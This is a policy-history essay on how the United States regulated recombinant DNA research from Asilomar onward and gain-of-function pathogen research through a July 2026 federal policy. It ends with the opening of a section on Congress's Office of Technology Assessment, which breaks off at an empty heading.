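Bacteria keep some of their genes on small loops of DNA called plasmids. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, join a piece of DNA from another species to the cut ends, and put the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign DNA each time it divides, so a flask of bacteria can supply large amounts of one gene or of the protein it encodes, such as human insulin. Talbot, an NIH official, points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the added DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands.

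The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, and this worried some of the people developing the technique. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson (1991), who became director of NIH in 1975, describes these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

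By June 1973 other researchers had joined plasmids from different sources. Biologists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and it turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974. Their letter, published that July, asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. Nobody could enforce the pause, but it seems to have held until the meeting.

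### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the participants himself, about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, sent an open letter calling for public participation, but the participants never formally discussed it.

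On the second day a working group proposed strict precautions for many kinds of experiment. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, demanded a show of hands from panel members with experience of organisms that cause epidemics. The panel admitted that it probably had too little. This was a real weakness, because one of the main fears was that a laboratory strain of *E. coli* might start an epidemic, and gene splicers were not the right people to judge that.

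The next evening, lawyers warned the scientists about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their work. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. Overnight, the organisers wrote a statement that allowed most work to resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and deferred some experiments. Only four or five people voted against it, among them James Watson, who had helped launch the pause.

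NIH's new advisory committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules. It finished writing full guidelines in December. Fredrickson admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he had barely heard of the enzymes involved when it began to look as though the job would fall to him. He insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

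The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment had three levels and relied on bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The basic level, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, researchers weakened K-12 further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. The guidelines set a physical and a biological level for each type of experiment they allowed, and banned a few types. A university that ignored them could lose its grants, but private companies had no such reason to comply.

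### Seven residents of Cambridge

On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) should do this research at all. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban it. Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended the moratorium until February 1977.

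The council also asked for a review board. Some people advised the city manager to seat supporters and opponents of the research alongside neutral citizens, but he rejected this because he expected it to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He appointed a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer, a doctor, a social worker, a community worker and a professor of urban policy. None had known anything about recombinant DNA, Talbot says. They met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day, and heard more than 75 hours of testimony from both sides, much as a jury would.

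The board accepted the research under NIH's guidelines, with extra conditions. In February 1977 the council voted nine to none to make these conditions law, with Vellucci in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required each institution to put a city-approved outsider on its safety committee, try to check whether the bacteria had colonised its laboratory workers, and report those workers' unusual illnesses. P3 experiments had to use bacteria of at least the EK2 standard, and the city banned anything NIH considered too hazardous for that combination. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*.

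The board's task was easier than it looks because NIH had already written the technical rules. Much of what the board added concerned who would watch the laboratories and who would hear about accidents, which lay people can judge well. Under one shrewd provision, laboratories in Cambridge still needed a city committee's approval if NIH lowered the containment for an experiment. The City of Cambridge has kept the law, with amendments, and its *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for the committee under a new name. Cambridge has since become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so local regulation can hardly have driven the industry away.

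The delay annoyed Harvard's scientists. Chira, in *Red Tape and DNA*, reports that workers in one laboratory blamed the moratorium when a University of California team beat them to a discovery in spring 1977. That autumn, senators questioned University of California scientists about their use of a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified.

### What the bills would have done

Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained after Asilomar that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private" (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*). He proposed a bill to create a national commission to study new biomedical science. The Senate passed it in May 1976, but it died in the House. In July he and Jacob Javits, a Republican, urged President Ford to make sure all researchers followed NIH's guidelines. The next year,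 a committee of federal agencies concluded that requiring this would take a new law.

Democrats introduced at least a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Kennedy put forward the Carter administration's version in April 1977, then rewrote it around an independent national commission. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which is hostile to the idea, the commission would have licensed research, sent inspectors and imposed fines of up to $10,000 a day. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that six of its eleven members would have been non-biologists. Parliament chose a similar design for the HFEA thirteen years later. Kennedy also wanted to let states and towns set stricter rules.

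In the House, Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the health subcommittee, preferred to leave regulation to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which oversaw NIH. By early 1978 he and Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, had settled on a two-year stopgap bill, described in *The Recombinant DNA Act* by Zimmerman, a congressional aide. The bill would have applied the containment rules in NIH's guidelines to everyone, whoever funded the work. The HEW secretary could revise the rules, exempt harmless experiments, inspect laboratories, and punish violations with a $5,000 fine or the loss of grants. A commission with no regulatory powers would study the long-term uses of genetic manipulation, and Congress would review the arrangement before it expired.

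This was the best of the bills because members did not have to write any biology into the law, and the expiry date would have given them a reason to revisit the law once they knew more. Fredrickson personally endorsed it.

### Why none passed

Zimmerman says the committees always meant to use NIH's safety standards. The 1977 bills stalled over procedural amendments, and the hardest argument was over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Harvard, which had recently quarreled with the city, lobbied intensively for an override. It and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Staggers asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Rogers replaced that draft with his own, but one aide still called the result "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win*. Environmental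 groups lobbied against an override, and Kennedy agreed with them. A House committee approved the bill in March 1978, but it never reached the floor of either chamber.

Many biologists opposed Kennedy's commission altogether. Harlyn Halvorson, who led the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the bill gave lay people too much authority, and 137 scientists at a conference in June 1977 signed a letter against it. Their case grew stronger as they became less worried about the research. Roy Curtiss, an Alabama microbiologist, had answered the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions in some respects, but in April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson with evidence for loosening them. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the bills were advancing just as some of those who had raised the alarm decided the work was safe.

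By June 1978 aides were saying that Kennedy had lost enthusiasm. He and another senator had asked HEW to impose the guidelines on everyone under an old power to control communicable disease, but the department's lawyers advised that doing so might exceed the secretary's authority.

More than 100 witnesses testified, and members disagreed mostly about local power and administrative procedure, which legislators understand well. Spivak and colleagues suggest that people in a position to act may not have understood the science, but that seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Members also had little reason to hurry, since the guidelines already covered most of the research. In 1976, thirty representatives asked for a study of recombinant DNA, but the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) appeared long after the bills had died.

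### Relaxing the rules

The 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, though Fredrickson says they needed revision within six months. He concedes that the drafters should have consulted more experts on infection. In June 1977, such experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. They drew partly on older knowledge, so a better-chosen group at Asilomar might have started with looser rules.

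NIH needed another eighteen months, two published drafts and two public hearings to finish the revision, which took effect on 2 January 1979. The revision lowered the containment required for most experiments, exempted some entirely, and let anyone propose further changes. NIH would publish each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, the advisory committee would vote, and an official would announce the decision. After that, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. France's scheduled reviews of its bioethics laws have run years late, but France has to amend a statute, which is harder than changing grant conditions as NIH did.

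Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, complained in 1978 that NIH was weakening the rules without any programme to measure the risk. He was right that NIH had none, and it did not plan one until 1979. But an opponent of the research had sued to block one of NIH's risk experiments, and did not lose the case until March 1978.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Fifty-one had registered safety committees with NIH by 1983. Companies also sought the agency's approval before growing altered bacteria in large volumes to make insulin and growth hormone.

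### Wise restraint or capture

The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, defends the scientists in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks the precautions delayed the research by two or three years at most, and were prudent because nobody in 1975 could estimate the danger. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the disasters that never happened, which is fair, since the participants could not have known the outcome.

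The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest because NIH paid for most of the research it was regulating, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Wald added that some pioneers of the technique sat on the boards of companies hoping to profit from it. The fullest critical history, Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), has chapters on "Defusing the Controversy" and "Derailing Legislation".

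The lobbying and Berg's invitation list support the charge of capture, but other evidence counts against it. The scientists began with rules that many of them soon found too strict, and the advisory committee met in public. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH investigated and restricted his grants for three years.

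The critics have a stronger case about the agenda. Berg had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of the new biology, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes, yet the organisers limited Asilomar to laboratory safety. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, many members of the public saw the research as the start of the human engineering that writers had debated since the 1960s. The scientists therefore answered a narrower question than the one that troubled these people. NIH's committee later returned to the subject and completed guidance on gene therapy in 1985, five years before the first authorised trial. The easiest part of the failed bills to regret losing is the House bill's study commission, which could have started earlier.

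The organisers also left out weapons, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* criticises this omission. It was reasonable to leave the subject to governments, because a treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). That trust proved misplaced when the Soviet Union, which had joined the treaty, secretly used genetic engineering to develop weapons, though no American grant condition could have prevented this.

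NIH's approach depended on conditions that few other fields share. Federal agencies funded most of the work and few private laboratories used the technique, so nearly everyone involved risked losing grants if they broke the rules. Once NIH lowered the containment levels, most experiments could go ahead without costly buildings, and laboratories could share the weakened bacteria. Companies that hoped to sell drugs made by altered bacteria had good reason to want NIH's approval.

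The danger also turned out to be small, so nobody knows whether voluntary compliance would have survived a serious accident, or a company that expected to make a fortune by ignoring the rules. The later disputes over pathogen research involved viruses that were dangerous before anyone altered them. Those disputes led the White House to pause some funding in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

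## Gain-of-function research: pauses ordered by the executive while Congress debated

Since 2014 the White House has twice halted federal funding for experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous, and rewritten the rules for funding them several times. Congress has held angry hearings, restricted funding for work in some foreign countries and debated several bills, but it has passed no law that defines these experiments or decides who may do them in the United States. Scientists, officials and senators have disagreed about which experiments each of the executive's definitions covered.

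### What the experiments are for

Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, includes any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, even routine work such as making bacteria produce insulin. The political dispute is about the small share of these experiments that could help a pathogen spread between people, make them sicker or get past their immunity.

Supporters point out that viruses keep changing, which is why manufacturers have to update flu vaccines every year. If scientists know which mutations would let an animal virus spread among people, health agencies can look for those mutations in infected poultry or cattle and begin preparing a vaccine early. Some virologists also hope to find drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

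Opponents answer that an escaped virus could kill people worldwide who never agreed to the risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, some would accept such experiments only if no safer method could bring the same public health benefit. They think safer methods exist, such as developing universal vaccines and learning to manufacture vaccines faster.

Comparing the benefits with the risks is hard because the data on accidents are poor. Laboratories report some incidents to NIH or other agencies, depending on the pathogen and the funder, but don't report others outside the institution. No single body collects all the reports. Some researchers correctly point out that other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data, but such estimates depend heavily on the judgement of whoever makes them.

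### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, spent two years reviewing what the research had achieved. Its report, *High Risk Research* (2026), which five House Republicans had requested, draws on 11 publications from scientific journals and similar sources, seven reports and policy documents on biosecurity, and interviews with eight experts. Seven of the 11 publications were commentaries and two were research articles, so GAO mostly collected opinions.

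Seven of the eight experts said that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one thought the advances were only incremental. They split evenly on vaccines and treatments. One said the research had helped scientists grow the Covid virus quickly in cell culture to test whether a vaccine worked. Another said that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. GAO picked half of the experts partly for their range of views, so the even split is weak evidence of opinion in the field.

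The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a benefit. Critics wanted to see a licensed product that came directly from one of the experiments. Supporters counted any study that contributed knowledge a later product relied on. Most basic biology would also fail the critics' standard, but it is reasonable to ask more of experiments that could start a pandemic.

The experts agreed much more about the danger. Seven thought the research could pose safety and security risks, while the eighth thought people overstated them. None of the publications identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research. One expert believed it had caused the Covid pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident and a natural origin were both possible.

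GAO had to write its own definition of gain-of-function research before it could begin. The definition included any research that adds, strengthens or removes a trait of a microorganism in a way that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. It covered a study of self-spreading vaccines meant to protect African wildlife from Ebola, even though the experiments had not made Ebola more likely to reach people.

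The auditors made a single, modest recommendation, that HHS publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps it takes to reduce risk, and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. HHS agencies already shared much of this information with the rest of the government. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

### The ferret studies and the first pause

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds, and it hardly spread from person to person. The government's biosecurity advisers first asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed their minds, and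 both papers appeared in 2012.

Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work in January 2012, much as Berg and his colleagues had paused theirs in 1974, and resumed it a year later. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government issued new policies the following month.

In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents. Senator Marshall's office lists two, the exposure of CDC staff to anthrax and the discovery of unsecured smallpox vials in a Maryland storage facility used by NIH and the FDA. Neither involved gain-of-function research, but in October the White House announced a pause. It stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop such experiments.

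NIH's infectious disease institute then sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming projects that it thought the pause covered. Some recipients later got a second letter clarifying which of their projects had to stop. The Congressional Research Service could not determine with certainty which of the 36 projects on the first list paused. Members of Congress can hardly have supervised the pause at the time if their own researchers could not reconstruct it from the documents.

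During the pause, NIH paid for an independent study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board recommended stricter review for a narrow class of experiments. In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, the White House advised departments on how to set up such reviews. HHS published its own procedure that December, and NIH lifted the pause after three years.

### Whether the Wuhan experiments counted

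In 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there worked with a bat virus called WIV1, which could already infect human cells in a dish. They replaced its spike protein, the part that attaches to a cell, with spikes from other bat coronaviruses, and found that the altered viruses could also infect human cells.

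Critics think the pause should have covered this work because it produced new SARS-related viruses that could infect human cells. Defenders answer that the starting virus could already infect them, so the new viruses had gained no function. NIH accepted the defenders' argument and also found that the work fell outside the 2017 procedure. This was a defensible reading of the pause, because the rule concerned an expected increase in harm or transmissibility, and nobody had shown one. But NIH, which most needed to judge the experiment correctly, was also funding it.

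NIH knew it might be wrong, so in 2016 it told EcoHealth to stop and report if any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had become sicker than mice infected with WIV1, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. It also said the viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid to have been its source.

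At Senate hearings in 2021, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci denied it. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded such research in the general sense of the term, but not as the government's rules defined it. A legislator could have asked NIH about such funding in 2014, seven years before Paul's accusation.

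### Four projects in seven years

Under the 2017 procedure, NIH staff referred a proposal to a panel at HHS if they expected the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. According to GAO, NIH had referred four projects since reviews began in 2018. The researchers changed three enough for HHS to fund them, and HHS did not fund the fourth. For most of this period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins listed in its separate rules on research that others could misuse.

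Four referrals may mean that very few researchers want to do such experiments, or that NIH read its own criteria narrowly. GAO asked HHS in 2023 to develop standard terms for deciding which proposals to refer, and HHS had not done so by December 2025. No other department had set up a procedure. The agency that chose the research also decided whether anyone else should examine it, a weakness Erwin Chargaff had noticed in the 1970s.

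The Biden administration published a new policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes it as covering more experiments than before but fewer than an earlier proposal. The policy's stricter category covered experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, if the result could spread uncontrollably and probably cause at least moderate disease, whichever virus the scientists started with. Reviewers would still have had to guess what the altered virus would do in people, which was the point in dispute over Wuhan.

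According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts called the policy the world's clearest set of rules for this research but wanted Congress to extend it to work done without federal money. They also wanted rules for computational tools, such as AI, that make it easier to design microbes and toxins.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump blocked it, after universities had spent a year preparing for it. He ordered his science office to replace it within 120 days and told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order also ended federal funding for such work by foreign institutions in "countries of concern", naming only China. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that two weeks later it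 was unclear whether the old distinctions between types of research would remain.

In June NIH gave researchers 13 days to report any work that met the order's definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Some scientists who had long wanted stricter rules cautiously welcomed the order, but others thought, probably rightly, that its wording was broad enough to stop fairly safe and useful studies. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says that NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated.

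### The policy of July 2026

The replacement arrived almost eleven months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at home and abroad, instead of sending it to a panel. NIH describes this as the first explicit prohibition. The policy lists seven outcomes that can make an experiment dangerous:

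1. making a biological agent's harmful effects worse, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life
2. weakening a useful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resist drugs or other protective measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
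5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the 1918 flu virus

The ban covers an experiment if it aims at one of these seven outcomes, achieves it or runs a substantial risk of achieving it, and if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Without the second condition, the ban would cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology. A standard way to learn how an antibiotic works, for example, is to expose bacteria to it and study the ones that become resistant.

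#### How a project gets through

Before applying for money, scientists must state in writing whether their project is dangerous or potentially dangerous. If it might be, they and a committee at their university weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding it, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, and a new independent, government-wide body reviews both. Its members will include officials and experts in microbiology, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security, and must have no conflicts of interest. The body should "to the extent practicable" answer within 90 days, or 30 for urgent cases, and must report publicly every year. It can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless.

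The review body only makes recommendations, and the agency funding the research decides. The body's main job is to make sure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and the required plan has to keep the experiment outside the banned category. The body therefore seems to have no power to approve a dangerous experiment on the grounds that its benefits are large. But a footnote to the definition calls for weighing benefits, such as new medicines, against possible harm. These provisions seem to conflict, and agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal.

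That may be why Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, said the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks the government intended to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology said the banned categories were so broad that they would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

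The penalties make the vagueness matter more. A scientist who realises during a project that it may have become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report this can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, and so can the university. The policy also requires grant recipients to accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly lies to get public money. A cautious university lawyer will advise researchers to avoid work close to the policy's limits, as CDC officials did after the gun rider.

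The White House described the change as a move from lists of pathogens to an assessment of risk. A list is easy to check but misses any virus that nobody has thought to add. A risk assessment can catch a new virus, but researchers can't be sure whether their experiment is covered until someone else has ruled on it. Nothing in virology is as easy to check as the 14-day limit on embryos, but agencies could publish worked examples of permitted and banned experiments, which would help researchers more than another definition.

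NIH is making a similar change to the guidelines it first issued for recombinant DNA in 1976. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the biosafety rules to all biological hazards, genetically altered or not, and remove some requirements for low-risk work. This is sensible, since a natural virus can be far more dangerous than an engineered bacterium.

#### Work done only on computers

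The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new forms of a biological agent, unless the project involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House promised an interagency group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined other executives and scientists the month before in asking Congress to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

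The exemption is easy to apply, and a virus that exists only as a computer file can't infect anyone. But the policy's definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself, and a good design for a more transmissible virus would surely qualify. Someone without a federal grant could then build the virus. Screening DNA orders would close part of this gap, because most people who wanted to make the virus would have to buy its genetic material.

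#### The second pause continues

Agencies had 90 days to create the review body and 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects suspended in 2025 must wait for both. Like the 2014 pause, the 2025 suspension was supposed to last months but has gone on for well over a year. It has produced less knowledge than the 2014 pause because the government commissioned no comparable study of the risks and benefits.

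### What Congress did

Congress's one clear decision was to restrict funding for foreign laboratories. The spending act for 2023 barred HHS from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens by foreign institutions in countries of concern, identified with help from the intelligence agencies. The act also required the White House to review its policy on such research regularly. Riders have since denied money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology by name. A laboratory's location is much easier to establish than what its viruses might do, but these limits do not cover experiments in the United States, such as those in Wisconsin.

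Hearings focused on the origin of Covid. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democrats found that explanation and a natural origin both still plausible. On 29 July 2026, the day after the White House released its new policy, Fauci declined to answer dozens of a Senate committee's questions, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). Congress has good reason to investigate how officials spent public money, but it can decide how to regulate the experiments without settling where Covid came from, because the case for control rests on the possibility of an escape.

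#### The Risky Research Review Act

The most serious bill came from Rand Paul and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would bar agencies from funding high-risk research on dangerous pathogens without the approval of a new Life Sciences Research Security Board. The president would appoint its nine members: an executive director who is a distinguished life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years, and no more than four could have worked for certain agencies, including Fauci's old institute. The president could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and would have to explain why to Congress.

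Unlike the HFEA, the board would consist mostly of scientists. But officials would have to examine participation in high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest. This arrangement keeps expertise on the board and is meant to keep out people with a stake in its decisions, as Senator Bartlett wanted. Finding five suitable scientists could be difficult in such a small field.

The bill's definition is better than those in the executive's policies. It names particular pathogens, including influenza A, the groups of coronaviruses that contain SARS and MERS, Ebola and plague, and also covers any other pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably in people and make them seriously ill. Ordinary seasonal flu is exempt unless scientists have added genes from a listed pathogen. The board could extend the list by a majority vote. Researchers could check most cases against the list, and Congress would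 not have to pass a new act for each newly discovered virus.

The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill 11 to 2 on 30 July 2025, with Democrats Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim voting against. According to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*, the committee had approved an earlier version in the previous Congress. Paul reported the bill to the full Senate on 17 September without a written report, so members have no committee document explaining its clauses. Modern Action, a service that tracks bills, still listed it on the Senate's calendar in August 2026. A similar House bill has not become law either. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

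It is unclear why such a popular bill stalled. The executive's suspension may have made it seem less urgent, as NIH's guidelines did with the recombinant DNA bills. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since BillTrack50 puts the board's budget at only $30 million a year. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, gave a better argument for leaving the matter to the executive, telling a Senate committee that oversight has to be flexible because policy seldom moves as fast as science. But the executive cancelled one policy the day before it took effect and issued the replacement almost a year late. A board with power to update its own list would also be flexible, and a new president could not abolish it with an order.

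#### The moratorium bill

Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican and a doctor, wanted to go further. His Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act would stop all federal research grants to any university or institute that conducts dangerous gain-of-function research. A university could lose its grants for cancer research or astronomy because of one privately funded virologist. The bill would reach private work at any institution that depends on federal money, but the penalty is far out of proportion to what most researchers there had done. AIP's *Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act of 2025* lists one co-sponsor, a Republican.

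Marshall asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. He said, with much more certainty than the evidence allows, that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic. But he had a good reason for wanting to put the president's ban into law, because a future president could otherwise lift it as easily as Trump blocked Biden's policy. He wanted the ban to last "at least until" someone could show Congress a foolproof way to do the research safely. No laboratory will ever be foolproof, so his temporary ban would in practice be permanent.

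### Florida's ban and privately funded research

In May 2023 Florida became the first state to ban this research. Its law prohibits any work reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, a term from the federal rules of 2017. The law defines this as a pathogen that scientists have made more transmissible or virulent and that is likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death. Viruses recovered from nature do not count. Researchers who apply for state or local money must declare whether their project falls within the definition, and the state health department can ask a court to stop a project that breaks the law.

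Florida's ban applies regardless of who funds the research, and the legislature passed it in one session. Congress has passed no such ban in the years since the ferret studies. Florida probably lost very little research, because the best-known American work of this kind took place in Wisconsin and North Carolina. Wisconsin legislators introduced a ban in 2023, but it did not pass. A ban in one state also does little to protect its residents, since a pandemic that began in Wisconsin would soon reach Florida.

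Congress could write a law that covered the whole country. The federal "select agents" programme already requires anyone who possesses dangerous pathogens or toxins on an official list to register, whether or not they receive public money. Congress strengthened the programme in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001, and 226 organisations were registered in 2023. Certain restricted experiments also need its approval. But it covers only what is on the list, so a laboratory could alter an unlisted virus without dealing with the programme.

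The July 2026 policy covers private work only indirectly. Institutions with federal life sciences grants must report dangerous or potentially dangerous experiments that others pay for. Institutions with no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls, and those that do not may find it harder to get grants later. A company that never intends to apply for grants has little reason to adopt the controls. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate that the private sector does about a quarter of the country's research on human pathogens.

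The White House acknowledged in the policy's first footnote that stopping all of this research in the United States would require further legislation. Trump's May 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, with a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers. More than eight months after that deadline, the White House promised in the footnote only that a working group would explore the options.

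## The Office of Technology Assessment: how Congress ran its own experts, and why it stopped

Congress had its own technology experts for just over twenty years. The Office of Technology Assessment opened in January 1974, produced about 750 assessments and shorter papers, and closed on 29 September 1995 because Congress stopped paying for it. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill that ended it, admitted to the House that OTA had "done a good job".

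### What Congress wanted, and what it feared

By the mid-1960s, Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, was worried about what technology was doing to the environment. He thought a body of experts could warn Congress about such side effects in time to prevent them. Many of his colleagues mainly wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that this second motive was stronger and explains why Congress kept such close control of the office.

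Larry Ruff, an economist, opposed the plan. He told the subcommittee that human societies are too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past technology. He thought Congress should make polluters pay a fee and leave the rest to the market. Critics in industry feared disguised regulation, or "technology harassment". Daddario replied that the office would not regulate anything, only help Congress understand complicated programmes. This reassured people but narrowed his idea, because an office that studies what committees are already working on will seldom give them early warning.

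By the time the bill reached the House floor in February 1972, members were more worried about their own power. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected that the committee's report called the office's board a "policymaking body". John Davis, who had taken over the bill from Daddario, agreed that the phrase was unfortunate and promised that the office would not take over any of Congress's functions. President Nixon signed the act that October.

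### The 1972 act

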